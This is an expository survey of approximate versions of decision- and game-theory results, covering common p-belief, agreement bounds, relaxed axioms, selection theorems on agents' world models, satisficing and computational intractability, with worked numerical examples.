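In a simplified version, Ann and Ben command two armies, and their enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak. A commander who holds back gets 0. If both attack a weak enemy, each gets 1. A commander who attacks alone, or attacks a strong enemy, gets −2. Attacking a weak enemy is therefore worthwhile only if the other commander attacks with probability above ⅔.

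Only Ann learns whether the enemy is weak. If it is, her computer sends a message to Ben's, and each computer automatically confirms every message it receives. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Ann and Ben then see how many messages their own computers sent.

1. If the enemy is strong, Ann holds back.
2. If Ben has received nothing, the enemy is almost certainly strong (the chance is 100 in 101), so he holds back.
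3. If Ann has sent one message and received no confirmation, either her message was lost, with probability 1%, or Ben's reply was, with probability 0.99%. She thinks it slightly more likely that Ben received nothing and will hold back, so she holds back too.
4. If Ben has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, the same reasoning applies to him, and so on for any number of messages.

Nobody ever attacks, although the computers send an average of 100 messages when the enemy is weak. If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, attacking together would be an equilibrium. More reliable computers don't help, because even if only one message in a million gets lost, the sender of an unconfirmed message still thinks the message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply.

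The attack becomes possible again if we also relax equilibrium. Suppose Ann attacks whenever the enemy is weak, and Ben attacks whenever he has received a message. The only mistake is that Ann attacks even when she gets no confirmation, which lowers her expected payoff by 0.51 but happens only about 1% of the time. Before any messages go out, she can therefore gain only 0.005 by changing her strategy, in a game where payoffs range from −2 to 1. By that measure the plan is a 0.005-equilibrium, even though the only exact equilibrium is never to attack. The plan no longer qualifies if each player's action must also be almost a best reply after they see their messages.

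### Common p-belief

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces knowledge with belief of at least probability p. An event is common p-belief if each person gives it a probability of at least p, is at least that confident that all the others do too, and so on. The levels still go on forever, but people can be slightly uncertain at each one.

An equivalent definition takes only one step to check. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least p. E is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened and everyone gives E a probability of at least p whenever that event happens.

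In the electronic mail game, the enemy's weakness is never common p-belief for any p of ½ or more, however many messages are sent. Let F be any event that might serve as the p-evident one, and let n be the smallest number of messages with which F can occur. F can't occur with no messages, because Ann would then know that the enemy is strong, so n is at least 1. When exactly n messages are sent, one of the commanders can't tell n from n − 1, and n − 1 is more likely. That commander gives F a probability below ½, so F is not p-evident.

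Now suppose Ann's computer sends one message and Ben's never confirms it. If the message arrives, Ben is certain that the enemy is weak and Ann is 99% sure that he knows. The enemy's weakness is then common 0.99-belief, which is above the threshold of ⅔, so there is an equilibrium in which Ann attacks whenever the enemy is weak and Ben attacks whenever he receives her message. Removing the confirmations therefore makes the attack possible, which illustrates the general point in Morris's *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (1999) that more information can reduce common p-belief. For a class of two-action games that includes this one, Morris also proves that the risky action can be part of an equilibrium only where it is common p-belief that the conditions are right for it, with p equal to the players' threshold.

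*Proximity of Information in Games with Incomplete Information* defines two information structures as close only if the players commonly believe that each individual's information is similar in both. An equilibrium under one structure then has ε-equilibria near it under any sufficiently close structure, and no weaker definition of closeness guarantees this.

Even a small change in the definition of common p-belief matters. In iterated p-belief, Ann believes E with probability p, believes with probability p that Ben does, believes with probability p that Ben believes that she does, and so on, and the same holds for Ben. When p = 1, this is equivalent to common p-belief. For any p below 1 and any r above ½, Morris constructs an event that is iterated p-belief almost all the time but never common r-belief. For p = 0.999 and r = 0.501, his example has more than 10¹³²¹³ states. In a model with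 a fixed number of states n, however, iterated p-belief implies common belief at the level 1 − 2ⁿ(1 − p). With ten states, p = 0.9999 guarantees a level of only about 0.90. As with equilibria in a fixed game, a close enough approximation is sufficient, but how close it must be depends on the size of the model.

### Agreeing to disagree, approximately

Robert Aumann proved the best-known theorem about common knowledge in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and then receive different information. If their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

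Monderer and Samet showed that if the agents' posterior probabilities are only common p-belief, they differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman's *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1996) halved this bound to 1 − p. For p = 0.95, the largest possible disagreement falls from ten percentage points to five. Neeman's bound also limits disagreement when 0 < p ≤ ½, where the older bound is at least 1 and therefore excludes nothing.

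The proof is short. Call the event X, and let r be Ann's probability for it and s be Ben's. Common p-belief supplies an event F that Ann can recognise and an event G that Ben can recognise, such that:

- X has probability r given F and probability s given G;
- G has probability at least p given F, and F has probability at least p given G.

Let m be the probability of X when both F and G happen. At least a share p of F lies in this overlap, so r is at least pm. The same argument for the event that X doesn't happen shows that 1 − r is at least p(1 − m). Together these give

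pm ≤ r ≤ pm + (1 − p).

Ben's probability s lies in the same interval, whose width is 1 − p. Morris gives a simpler proof, under a weaker assumption, that each probability is within 1 − p of m, so the two errors add up to at most 2(1 − p).

Neeman also proves that his bound is the best possible. His example for p = 0.9 can be described as a random draw from eleven numbered balls. Ann learns only whether the ball is number 11, and Ben learns only whether it is number 1. If it is number 5, Ann is certain that it isn't number 11, while Ben gives this a probability of 0.9, because number 11 is one of the ten balls he still considers possible. Both also give a probability of 0.9 to the ball being one of numbers 2 to 10, and they hold these same beliefs whenever it is. Their probabilities that it isn't number 11 are therefore common 0.9-belief, but differ by 0.1.

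Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, extend the result to models with a continuum of states, such as those with normally distributed signals. They use an event B that each person can recognise except for an error of at most a share δ of B's probability, and during which the two people's probabilities are as stated except for a share ε. If 3δ + 2ε ≤ 1, the disagreement is at most

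(2δ + ε)/(1 + δ).

For the eleven balls, B is the event that the ball is numbered 2 to 10. Each person can recognise B for all but one of these nine balls, so δ = 1/9, ε = 0 and the bound is 0.2, twice the true disagreement. This version has the advantage of being more general. In a continuous model, the chance that a person's probability is exactly 0.37, for example, is typically zero, so Pawlowitsch and colleagues also allow each person's probability to lie anywhere in a known range.

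Many levels of exact knowledge, by contrast, don't limit disagreement in this way. Suppose the chance of losing a message in the electronic mail game is raised to ½, and Ann and Ben are asked for the probability that the lost message was one of hers. Whenever the enemy is weak, Ann says ⅔ and Ben says ⅓, because each is unsure between two consecutive stopping points and thinks the earlier one twice as likely. If ten messages are sent, they both know these two numbers, both know that they both know them, and so on for nine levels. More messages add more levels, but the gap stays at ⅓. By the argument about the smallest n, the two probabilities are common p-belief only for p up to ⅓, and Neeman's theorem then allows a gap of up to ⅔.

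Agreement requires less than coordination does. Morris calls an event weak common p-belief when it would be common p-belief if people ignored some of their information. He proves that weak common p-belief limits disagreement to 2(1 − p) and also limits the gains that two people can both expect from a bet with each other. As a partial converse, if an event that depends on finitely many states is nowhere weak common p-belief, there is some quantity between 0 and 1 whose expected value the two people disagree about by at least (1 − p)/2 throughout that event.

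If each message has a 1% chance of being lost, the enemy's weakness is weak common 0.99-belief once Ben has received a message, because the commanders could ignore every message after the first. They also almost agree about whose message was lost, since Ann gives a probability of 50.25% that it was Ann's message and Ben gives 49.75%. They still can't attack together, because neither can ignore a missing confirmation when deciding what to do.

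## Which theorems carry over, and what decides it

Some of these results have tight bounds and others have bounds too loose to use. The table compares the main results, with ε as the size of the violation.

| Subject | What we relax | Unit of violation | Unit of distance | Bound on distance | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks | Reduction of compound lotteries | Chance of the best prize | Chance of the best prize | (prizes − 1) × ε; at best, grows like the logarithm of the number of prizes | Approximate |
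| Unknown probabilities | Independence | Dollars | Dollars | 2ε for any number of states | Approximate; exact if scaling never changes a ranking |
| Hedging | Uncertainty aversion | Dollars | Dollars | (states) × ε | Approximate |
| Delay, proportional error | Stationarity | Ratio of discount factors | Log of the discount factor | log(1 + ε) | Approximate |
| Delay, error in later money | Stationarity | Money at the later date | Log of the discount factor | 0 | Exact |
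| Delay, continuous time | Stationarity | Length of delay | Log of present value | λε | Approximate |
| Degrees of belief | Additivity | Probability | Probability | 18.7ε for any number of states | Approximate |
| Consumer choice | GARP | Share of the budget | Share of the budget | ε | Approximate |
| Group utility | Pareto condition | Planner's utility | Planner's utility | ε/2 for any group | Approximate |
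| Voting | Absence of cycles | Share of profiles | Share of profiles | Proportional to the cube root of ε | Approximate |
| Games | Nash equilibrium | Gain from switching | Shift in probabilities | No rate for all games | Approximate in each finite game |
| Agreement | Common knowledge | 1 − p | Probability | 1 − p | Approximate |

Both conclusions are exact because a fixed tolerance becomes negligible as the payments grow without limit or the discount factor approaches zero.

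### The general argument from compactness

The compactness argument about ε-equilibria also works outside games. It applies when a continuous function f measures how badly an object x violates a condition, with f(x) = 0 exactly when x satisfies it, and the possible objects form a compact set. The object could be a preference, a list of prices or a set of strategies. For finite lists of numbers, compact means closed and bounded.

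For any distance δ > 0, the objects at least δ away from every exact solution also form a compact set, so f has a smallest value m on that set. None of these objects is an exact solution, so m is positive. Every object that violates the condition by less than m is therefore within δ of an exact solution.

This is a simple case of Anderson's principle. Fajardo and Keisler describe the conditions it covers, which they call closed. These include equations and weak inequalities between continuous functions, and we can combine them with "and" and "or" but can't negate them. Strict preference isn't a closed condition, because x can be strictly better than y at every step of a sequence and only equally good in the limit. GARP refers to strict preference, which is why purchases that satisfy GARP can converge to purchases that violate it.

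The argument gives no rate, because m depends on how quickly f rises away from the solutions. Between 0 and 1, both x² and x²⁰ are zero only at x = 0. If x² is at most 0.01, x is at most 0.1, but if x²⁰ is at most 0.01, x can be as large as 0.79. *On what is the almost-near principle* (2012) focuses on the functions themselves and defines an "Almost-Near property" for them.

Compactness is also a strong assumption. The continuous utility functions that run from 0 to 1 on a set of lotteries don't form a compact set under uniform distance, because they can oscillate faster and faster without converging. To apply the argument to them, we would have to limit how fast utility can change. The theorem on compound lotteries doesn't need this limit, and it also gives a rate.

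On an unbounded domain, the conclusion can simply be false. Consider the axiom that each extra dollar adds as much utility as the one before, and suppose someone's utility for x dollars is

u(x) = x + 0.00005x².

Each dollar adds 0.0001 more to u than the last, so the violation is tiny everywhere. Between $0 and $100, some straight line stays within 0.0625 of u. Between $0 and $10,000, even the best line is off by as much as 625. Over all amounts, no line stays within any fixed distance of u.

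Hyers's theorem also applies to an unlimited range, but its condition must hold for amounts of every size, so errors that build up gradually eventually violate it. For this utility function, u(2x) differs from 2u(x) by 1 when x is 100 and by 10,000 when x is 10,000.

### What makes the difference

A theorem carries over most easily if we can turn its axiom into an equation whose stability mathematicians have already studied. Chambers and Echenique do this for independence by using sure amounts of money as the scale, and for stationarity by using logarithms. Transitivity and GARP are about the order of options rather than sums or averages, so they need other proofs.

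If payments can grow without limit, the doubling argument works, but it covers only people whose violations stop growing. An upper limit on payments also limits everyone's violations, but the guarantee then depends on the shape of the set of options, such as whether it is a cube or a simplex.

How errors combine also matters. Mixing lotteries averages their errors, whereas joining events adds them. But a proof in which errors add up doesn't show that the true bound grows, since Kalton and Roberts found a constant bound for events by another method.

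Most of the bounds apply to the largest violation, but the voting theorem limits how often violations occur. An average or a frequency can be low even when one error is serious. If one comparison in a thousand is off by 1 and the rest are exact, the average error is only 0.001. A theorem that starts from an average can therefore usually guarantee only that most cases are close to the standard. The voting theorem, for example, doesn't limit what a rule does on any particular profile.

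Most of these theorems relax one axiom and keep the others exact, but sometimes we can relax two. Nascimento assumes that the planner maximises expected utility exactly. Suppose instead that the planner's utility u₀ is only within η of an expected utility function ℓ, and that u₀(x) ≥ u₀(y) − ε whenever every member finds x at least as good as y. Then ℓ(x) ≥ ℓ(y) − (ε + 2η) for the same x and y. By Nascimento's theorem, ℓ is within ε/2 + η of a weighted sum of the members' utilities, so u₀ is within ε/2 + 2η of that sum.

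If ε is 0.1 and the planner violates reduction by up to 0.01 on lotteries over eleven prizes, η is at most 0.034 and the total is 0.118. The number of prizes doesn't affect Nascimento's bound, but it matters here because η depends on it. The same reasoning doesn't work for the members, because a tiny error can reverse a member's ranking of two nearly equal lotteries. The group is then no longer unanimous, so the Pareto condition doesn't apply.

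### Additive separability

Several well-known theorems have no settled approximate version. One is Gérard Debreu's theorem about options with several dimensions, such as a holiday that combines a means of travel with a hotel. A preference is separable if the features that two options share never affect their ranking, so someone who prefers the train to the plane when staying at one hotel must also prefer it when staying at another. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) gives the formal definition, which applies to every subset of the dimensions. Debreu proved that if at least three dimensions matter, a continuous separable preference has a utility function that is a sum of one function for each dimension.

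A natural relaxation is to let a change in the shared features alter the difference in utility between two options by at most ε. With two dimensions, choose a reference option (x₀, y₀), and let g(x) = U(x, y₀) and h(y) = U(x₀, y) − U(x₀, y₀). Then

U(x, y) − g(x) − h(y) = [U(x, y) − U(x₀, y)] − [U(x, y₀) − U(x₀, y₀)].

The right side is the effect of changing the shared feature from y₀ to y, so the sum g + h is within ε of U. Applying the same argument to one dimension at a time gives a bound of (n − 1)ε for n dimensions. If each dimension has only two possible values, we can treat U as a function on events, and the Kalton–Roberts theorem gives a bound of 18.7ε for any n. There may also be a bound that doesn't depend on n when the dimensions have many values, but that is a conjecture.

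*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), which models human preferences between pairs of options, measures the same distance directly. It defines the "additive defect" of a utility U(x, y) as its uniform distance from functions of the form g(x) + h(y). If that distance is D, each of the four utilities in the equation above differs from its additive approximation by at most D, so ε is at most 4D. The violation and the distance are therefore within a factor of four of each other.

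The remaining difficulty is to find the right scale. If a person values a bundle by multiplying the amounts of three goods, the product isn't additive but its logarithm is, so the preference is exactly separable. The usual way to construct an additive scale from choices is to find an improvement in one dimension that exactly offsets a fixed loss in another, then repeat this from the new starting point. With a relaxed axiom, each repetition can add an error, as in the example with dollars. It therefore seems likely, though this too is a conjecture, that an approximate theorem based only on rankings holds over a limited range, with an error bound that grows with the number of steps.

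A related kind of separability lets an economist replace several inputs to production with one aggregate. In *Approximate Aggregation and the Leontief Conditions*, Fisher (1969) found that a good approximate aggregate requires the exact conditions for aggregation to hold approximately, unless the functions become increasingly irregular as the approximation improves. The exception arises because functions can be close while their slopes differ. For example, x + 0.001 sin(1,000x) is always within 0.001 of x, but its slope varies between 0 and 2. According to Nascimento, Mak gave a sharper result in 1988 that relates the degree of near separability to the distance from a truly separable function.

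### Savage's sure-thing principle

Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices among acts, whose consequences depend on an unknown state of the world. Under his sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event doesn't happen, their ranking must not depend on those shared consequences. This is separability with states in place of dimensions, so with n states the same relaxation gives a bound of (n − 1)ε on the distance to a sum of one function per state.

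*On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that the axiom involves four acts, whereas Savage's illustration, about a businessman, involves only two. It argues that the illustration better fits the dominance principle, which applies when two acts are ranked the same way in every state. The distinction matters for an approximate version because relaxing dominance isn't enough to keep valuations close to subjective expected utility. Someone with maxmin preferences never chooses an act that pays less than another in every state, yet at high stakes their valuations can be arbitrarily far from subjective expected utility.

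For simple bets, the relaxed sure-thing principle leads to probabilities. Let f(A) be the equivalent chance of a bet that pays the best prize if A happens and the worst otherwise. This bet is worth f(A) more than receiving the worst prize for certain. If we change both acts to pay the best prize when C happens, where A and C exclude each other, the difference becomes f(A ∪ C) − f(C). The relaxed principle allows the difference to change by at most ε, so f is almost additive, and there is a probability measure within 38.4ε of it.

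A full theorem would also have to relax the further axioms Savage uses to ensure that a prize's value doesn't depend on the state. His theory also requires infinitely many states, for which (n − 1)ε gives no bound, so acts with many possible prizes would need the conjectured constant for separability. An approximate version looks likely for a few states, but is much less certain in Savage's own setting.

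The closest existing work starts from data rather than from the axiom. Echenique and colleagues applied their measure of distance from expected utility to three large experiments. They found that many participants' choices were consistent with maximising some utility function, but not with maximising expected utility.

### Incomplete preferences

A person may be unable to compare some options. *Generalized Qualitative Probability* (2014) gives the example of someone reluctant to say whether a Republican victory in the 1996 presidential election was more likely than a coin landing heads. It develops a theory like Savage's in which the person ranks only some pairs of events, and derives the sure-thing principle in that setting. It leaves the corresponding theory of utility for further work.

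For lotteries, a natural relaxation of completeness limits how wide the gaps in a person's ranking can be. Suppose a person ranks a lottery above a 40% chance of the best prize and below a 45% chance, but can't compare it with any chance in between. This gap is 0.05, and the relaxed axiom requires every gap to be at most ε.

In this case an approximate version follows from a known exact theorem. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that if a preference satisfies independence and continuity but not completeness, there is a set of expected utility functions such that the person finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high a value as q. If we give the best prize a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, the gap for each lottery is the width of the range of values that these functions assign to it. Any two of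 the functions are therefore within ε of each other, and we can use any one of them, v, as the approximation. The person never ranks two lotteries in the opposite order to v, and can always rank them if their v values differ by more than 2ε.

The proof requires exact independence. We could probably relax both axioms together, since independence alone has an approximate version, but we would first need an approximate version of Dubra et al.'s theorem.

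### Plans and new information

Dynamic consistency requires people to stick to their earlier plans after receiving new information. Suppose a person maximises expected utility both before and after learning that an event E has happened. If they are dynamically consistent for all bets, they must use Bayesian updating, which means their new probability for any event A is P(A | E), the share of E's original probability that falls on cases where A also happens.

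We can relax consistency by allowing departures from the plan that cost at most ε, as judged in advance. Suppose the person's actual probability for A after learning E is q. Consider a $1 ticket on A whose price c lies between q and P(A | E), with the sale cancelled if E doesn't happen. The person's decision about the ticket after learning E is the opposite of their plan, and the expected cost in advance is P(E) × |P(A | E) − c|. Since c can be as close to q as we like,

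|q − P(A | E)| ≤ ε / P(E).

If ε is one cent and E's prior probability was 50%, the new probability is within 0.02 of the Bayesian one. If E's prior probability was 1%, the bound is 1, so any new probability is acceptable. If we instead judge the cost after the person learns E, the bound is ε for every event, but the axiom is much stricter about rare events.

This calculation assumes that the person maximises expected utility exactly at both times. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) starts instead from a plan that specifies a choice for each state of the evidence, and considers three versions of the sure-thing principle. The weakest version is enough to represent the plan by conditional expected utility if the states of evidence form a branching tree, but in general even the strongest is not enough. An approximate theorem with a bound that falls to zero as ε does therefore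 needs further assumptions about the evidence. Such a theorem seems likely to hold for trees with a few rounds of learning, but this is still a conjecture, and the errors could add up from one round to the next.

### Selection theorems

Thomas Kwa asked the same question about selection theorems, which infer an agent's internal structure from its good performance. One of his examples is the 1970 good regulator theorem, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He suggested that an almost optimal regulator might have to contain an approximate model.

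Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result of this kind. Their agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, where each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. It receives goals made up of as many as n successive steps, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From its choices alone, one can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

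√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The estimate comes from giving the agent a choice between two goals. Both involve trying the action repeatedly, but one requires reaching the second state at most k times and the other requires reaching it more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. The value of k at which the agent switches goals shows roughly how often the action works. For P = ½, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.075.

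The result requires long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's goals concern only the next step, it can be optimal even though its choices reveal nothing useful about P. Such an agent must pick the action most likely to succeed, but it does not need to represent how likely that is.

Their theorem covers agents that never randomise and that observe the state fully. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions, but requires δ to be below ½ for agents that randomise. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two ways to succeed always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, even if it contains no information about the environment.

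In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of test goals, and concludes that the estimated probabilities are accurate on average. Replacing the worst case with an average weakens the guarantee. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the error tends to zero as the goals get longer, even if δ stays the same, whereas in Nayebi's, an average shortfall of 2% keeps the error bound at 0.02 or higher however long the goals are.

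*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) gives a further result, about the memory of an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. Suppose two environments require different actions in the same state, and any nearly optimal agent must pass through that state. If the agent's memory were the same in both, it would act the same way in both and do badly in at least one. If a wrong action there lowers expected value by 0.5, and the agent is always within 0.05 of the optimum, it can choose wrongly at most 10% of the time in each environment. The distributions of its memory in the two environments must therefore differ by at least 80% of the maximum possible.

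## Good-enough choice and the cost of deciding

People probably violate the axioms of decision theory because they have limited time, information and computing power. Theories of bounded rationality start from these limits, whereas an approximate representation theorem takes a small violation of an axiom as given. Leonard Savage described the problem these limits create for his own theory in a 1967 passage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reproduces. The theory requires people to act on every logical consequence of what they know, so someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π should calculate it first, which would be foolish if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that trying would lead to paradox.

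### Satisficing

Herbert Simon, who introduced the term bounded rationality, proposed in the 1950s that people often satisfice. They set an aspiration level, which is the least they will accept, look at options one at a time, and take the first that reaches it. In chess, one of his examples, calculating the best move would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, so a player has to settle for a good one.

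An ε-maximiser also accepts less than the best, but only an option within ε of the best available. Suppose someone rates flats from 0 to 1 and will accept anything from 0.7 up. The first flat they see is a 0.5 and the second a 0.72, so they take the second. They have lost 0.03 if the best flat on the market is a 0.75, or 0.28 if it is a 1, but they never find out which. An ε-maximiser with ε = 0.05 would accept the 0.72 if the best flat were a 0.75 and refuse it if the best were a 1, so they need to know how good the best flat is.

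For a single decision with a fixed aspiration level, we can ignore the search and set ε to the best option's value minus that level. But the ε for a given level can vary between markets. If no flat reaches 0.7, the satisficer has to lower the level or go without, whereas an ε-maximiser can always choose something from a finite list.

Dziewulski compares what satisficing and approximate maximisation imply for observed choices. In his definition, a satisficer's aspiration level can vary from one menu to the next, but if an option is acceptable, every option on the same menu that is at least as good must be acceptable too. All approximate maximisers satisfice, but some satisficers don't approximately maximise anything. Suppose a person takes a small box of chocolates when the alternative is a large box of biscuits, and a small box of biscuits when the alternative is a large box of chocolates.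 If large boxes are obviously better than small ones of the same kind, the first choice reveals a strict preference for small chocolates over small biscuits, and the second reveals the opposite. An approximate maximiser therefore couldn't make both choices, but a satisficer could, by having a high aspiration level on the first occasion and a low one on the second.

This difference disappears in shopping data, where anyone who can afford a larger bundle can also afford a smaller one. Dziewulski proves that in such cases the two theories explain exactly the same lists of purchases, so we can't tell from the purchases whether the consumer compared all the bundles or stopped at the first acceptable one.

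A fixed aspiration level amounts to a utility function that is 1 above some cutoff and 0 below it. In *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, Li, Wang and Zhou (2025) allow the function to differ from these values by up to ε. They prove that it still determines a single cutoff if ε is below ½, because between two different cutoffs its value would have to be within ε of both 0 and 1.

Economists who study search have also worked out where the cutoff should be. If each viewing costs 0.02 and ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one more viewing improves on a flat rated a by (1 − a)²/2 on average. This equals the cost when a is 0.8, so the best rule is to accept the first flat rated 0.8 or higher, which takes five viewings on average. If viewings cost 0.08, the best cutoff is 0.6. Satisficing is exactly optimal once we count the cost of searching, but the person has to know how the ratings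 are distributed to set the right cutoff.

### The best procedure for its cost

In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard for computer programs called bounded optimality. A program meets it if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, applied this standard to psychology, with the limits of the mind in place of those of the machine. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths's theory of resource rationality also puts a price on using the mind. The best procedure is the one that maximises

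expected utility of the resulting choice − expected cost of making it.

Suppose one of two hotels is worth $10 more to a traveller than the other, but the traveller doesn't know which. Each online review favours the better hotel with probability 70%, independently of the others, and takes 30 cents' worth of time to read. The traveller chooses the hotel favoured by most of the reviews they read.

| Reviews read | Chance of choosing the better hotel | Expected gain | Cost of reading | Net value |
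|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | $5.00 | $0.00 | $5.00 |
| 1 | 70.0% | $7.00 | $0.30 | $6.70 |
| 3 | 78.4% | $7.84 | $0.90 | $6.94 |
| 5 | 83.7% | $8.37 | $1.50 | $6.87 |
| 7 | 87.4% | $8.74 | $2.10 | $6.64 |

Reading three reviews has a higher net value than reading five, even though five lead to better choices. If the traveller skips the third review when the first two agree, the choice never changes and the net value rises to $7.11. The best procedure is to keep reading until one hotel is two reviews ahead. This takes 3.4 reviews on average, finds the better hotel 84.5% of the time and has a net value of $7.41.

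This traveller loses $1.55 on average compared with always choosing the better hotel. An approximate representation theorem takes the size of such departures as given, but here we can calculate it from the cost of reading. If a review costs 10 cents instead of 30, the best rule is to keep reading until one hotel leads by four, and the average loss falls to 33 cents.

Savage's worry also applies to how the traveller finds the best rule, since comparing procedures takes effort too. A common answer is that evolution and learning have already done much of the comparing. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, reply that this only moves the problem. If finding a good procedure is too hard for a mind, we need some reason to think that evolution could do it.

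### What a nearby utility function contributes

An approximation guarantee can give these theories a simpler objective. A person's utility u for lotteries over eleven prizes may follow no simple formula, but an expected utility v within δ of u needs only one number for each prize. Maximising v instead of u loses at most 2δ in utility. If the search stops within η of the maximum of v, the total loss is at most 2δ + η. Using v is therefore worthwhile whenever the effort it saves is worth more than that. With δ = 0.02 and η = 0.01, the bound equals five percentage points in the chance of winning the best prize.

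The guarantee doesn't provide a procedure for maximising the objective. An objective such as winning at chess can be simple to state but very hard to maximise.

It also does not explain why the person departs from the standard theory, and the reason affects how we should interpret the loss. Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose that two options are hard to compare when each is much better than the other in some respect. They show that this difficulty can produce what looks like distorted probabilities or hyperbolic discounting. On their account, some of the difference between u and v is due to mistakes. An adviser who maximises v would correct those mistakes, so the "loss" of up to 2δ might be a gain. If the person cares about certainty for its own sake, as some defenders of Allais's choices believe, the loss is real, but Chambers and Echenique's theorems give the same δ in both cases.

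### Is approximate choice easier?

Much of the appeal of good-enough choice comes from assuming that it takes less computation than finding the best option. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij point out in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this is often false. Their example is a problem that appears in many models of thought. Given some observations and a network of probabilistic links, the task is to judge each hypothesis true or false so that the whole explanation is as probable as possible.

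Finding the most probable explanation is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest. Even finding one with a probability of at least q is NP-hard, for any fixed q between 0 and 1. This last task is satisficing with an aspiration level of q, so lowering the level doesn't make the general problem tractable. Roughly, this is because a network can encode a logical puzzle so that only a solution to the puzzle has a high probability. Anyone who could always find a good enough explanation quickly could therefore also solve the puzzles quickly.

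These results concern the hardest cases. Kwisthout and colleagues accept that approximate methods often work well in practice, but attribute this to the kinds of problem people use them on. If the network is close enough to a tree, for instance, even the exact problem is tractable. So a theorist who claims that people approximate has to say which kinds of problem those people face.

The type of approximation matters too. An additive margin can be vacuous when probabilities are small. If the most probable explanation has a probability of only 0.005, every explanation is within 0.01 of it, so any choice meets a margin of 0.01.

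Some psychologists reply that people only behave as if they performed these calculations, just as birds fly without knowing aerodynamics. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) examine five meanings of "as if", including that people use heuristics and that evolution did the calculations in advance, and conclude that none avoids the difficulty. Something still has to produce the behaviour, and there is no evidence that any physical process can solve NP-hard problems efficiently. The bird analogy fails because flight doesn't require solving such a problem. In a related paper, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham recommend revising the theory of what people compute instead of adding heuristics to an intractable theory.

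Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, applies the same constraint to expected utility. A person makes n decisions at once, such as how to invest in n assets. Their choices are tractable if some algorithm could make them in a time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description. Suppose the person's choices are tractable and maximise expected utility, and it doesn't matter which decision produces which outcome. Camara proves that, unless P = NP, the person's utility must be a sum of separate utilities, one for each decision. The person can then consider each decision in isolation, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. An investor who cares only about total income must then be risk-neutral.

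When the decisions differ in kind, some of them can interact, as long as the interactions are few. For example, someone can plan which coat or sunscreen to buy for each place they might live, and then choose the place.

Few people are neutral towards risk, so suppose an investor's true objective is the square root of total income. Two investments each offer a choice between $100 if a coin lands heads and $81 if it lands tails, and one toss decides both. A narrow bracketer chooses heads both times because $100 is more than $81. This gives $200 half the time and an expected square root of 7.07. A greedy investor decides in order, taking account of earlier choices but not later ones. They choose heads and then tails, which gives the highest possible expected square root, 9.5.

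The difference grows with more decisions. In a case with 100 investments and 100 equally likely states, the investor chooses one state for each investment to pay out in. The payout is about $1, but very slightly more in state 1. A narrow bracketer therefore picks state 1 every time, which secures only about a tenth of what spreading the bets would.

Assuming a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, Camara proves that this failure extends to many objectives, including the square root of the total. For these objectives, no tractable choices that satisfy the expected utility axioms can guarantee any fixed share of the best result as the number of decisions grows. The greedy rule guarantees at least half of the best result but violates the axioms. A person who follows the axioms could also calculate the greedy choice and take it whenever it is better than their own. They would never do worse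 on any menu and would sometimes do better, but their choices would no longer satisfy the axioms.

Camara's result shows that moving closer to the axioms can make a person with limited computing power worse off. This is consistent with the approximate theorems, because the greedy rule's violations of the axioms need not be small. The result also limits how far simpler objectives can help. If a utility function that we could tractably maximise always stayed between 90% and 100% of the investor's true objective, maximising it would secure at least 90% of the best result. Camara's theorem rules out that guarantee, so no such function exists when the number of decisions is large.

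### Flat maxima

Even when we can find a nearly best option, it may look nothing like the best one. Suppose the utility of saving a share x of one's income is

U(x) = 1 − (x − 0.3)².

The best share to save is 30%, but any share between 20% and 40% gives a result within 0.01 of the best. The highest saver in this range saves twice as much as the lowest. In general, if the loss is k(x − x*)², an ε-maximiser can be as far as √(ε/k) from the best choice x*. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 narrows the range only by a factor of 10.

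Psychologists use the term "flat maximum" when options near the best one are almost as good. The slope of a smooth utility function is zero at its peak, so a small error in the choice has an even smaller effect on utility. Robyn Dawes found something similar in statistical prediction in 1979, when he showed that giving every predictor the same weight often works almost as well as calculating the best weights, although the two sets of weights can be very different.

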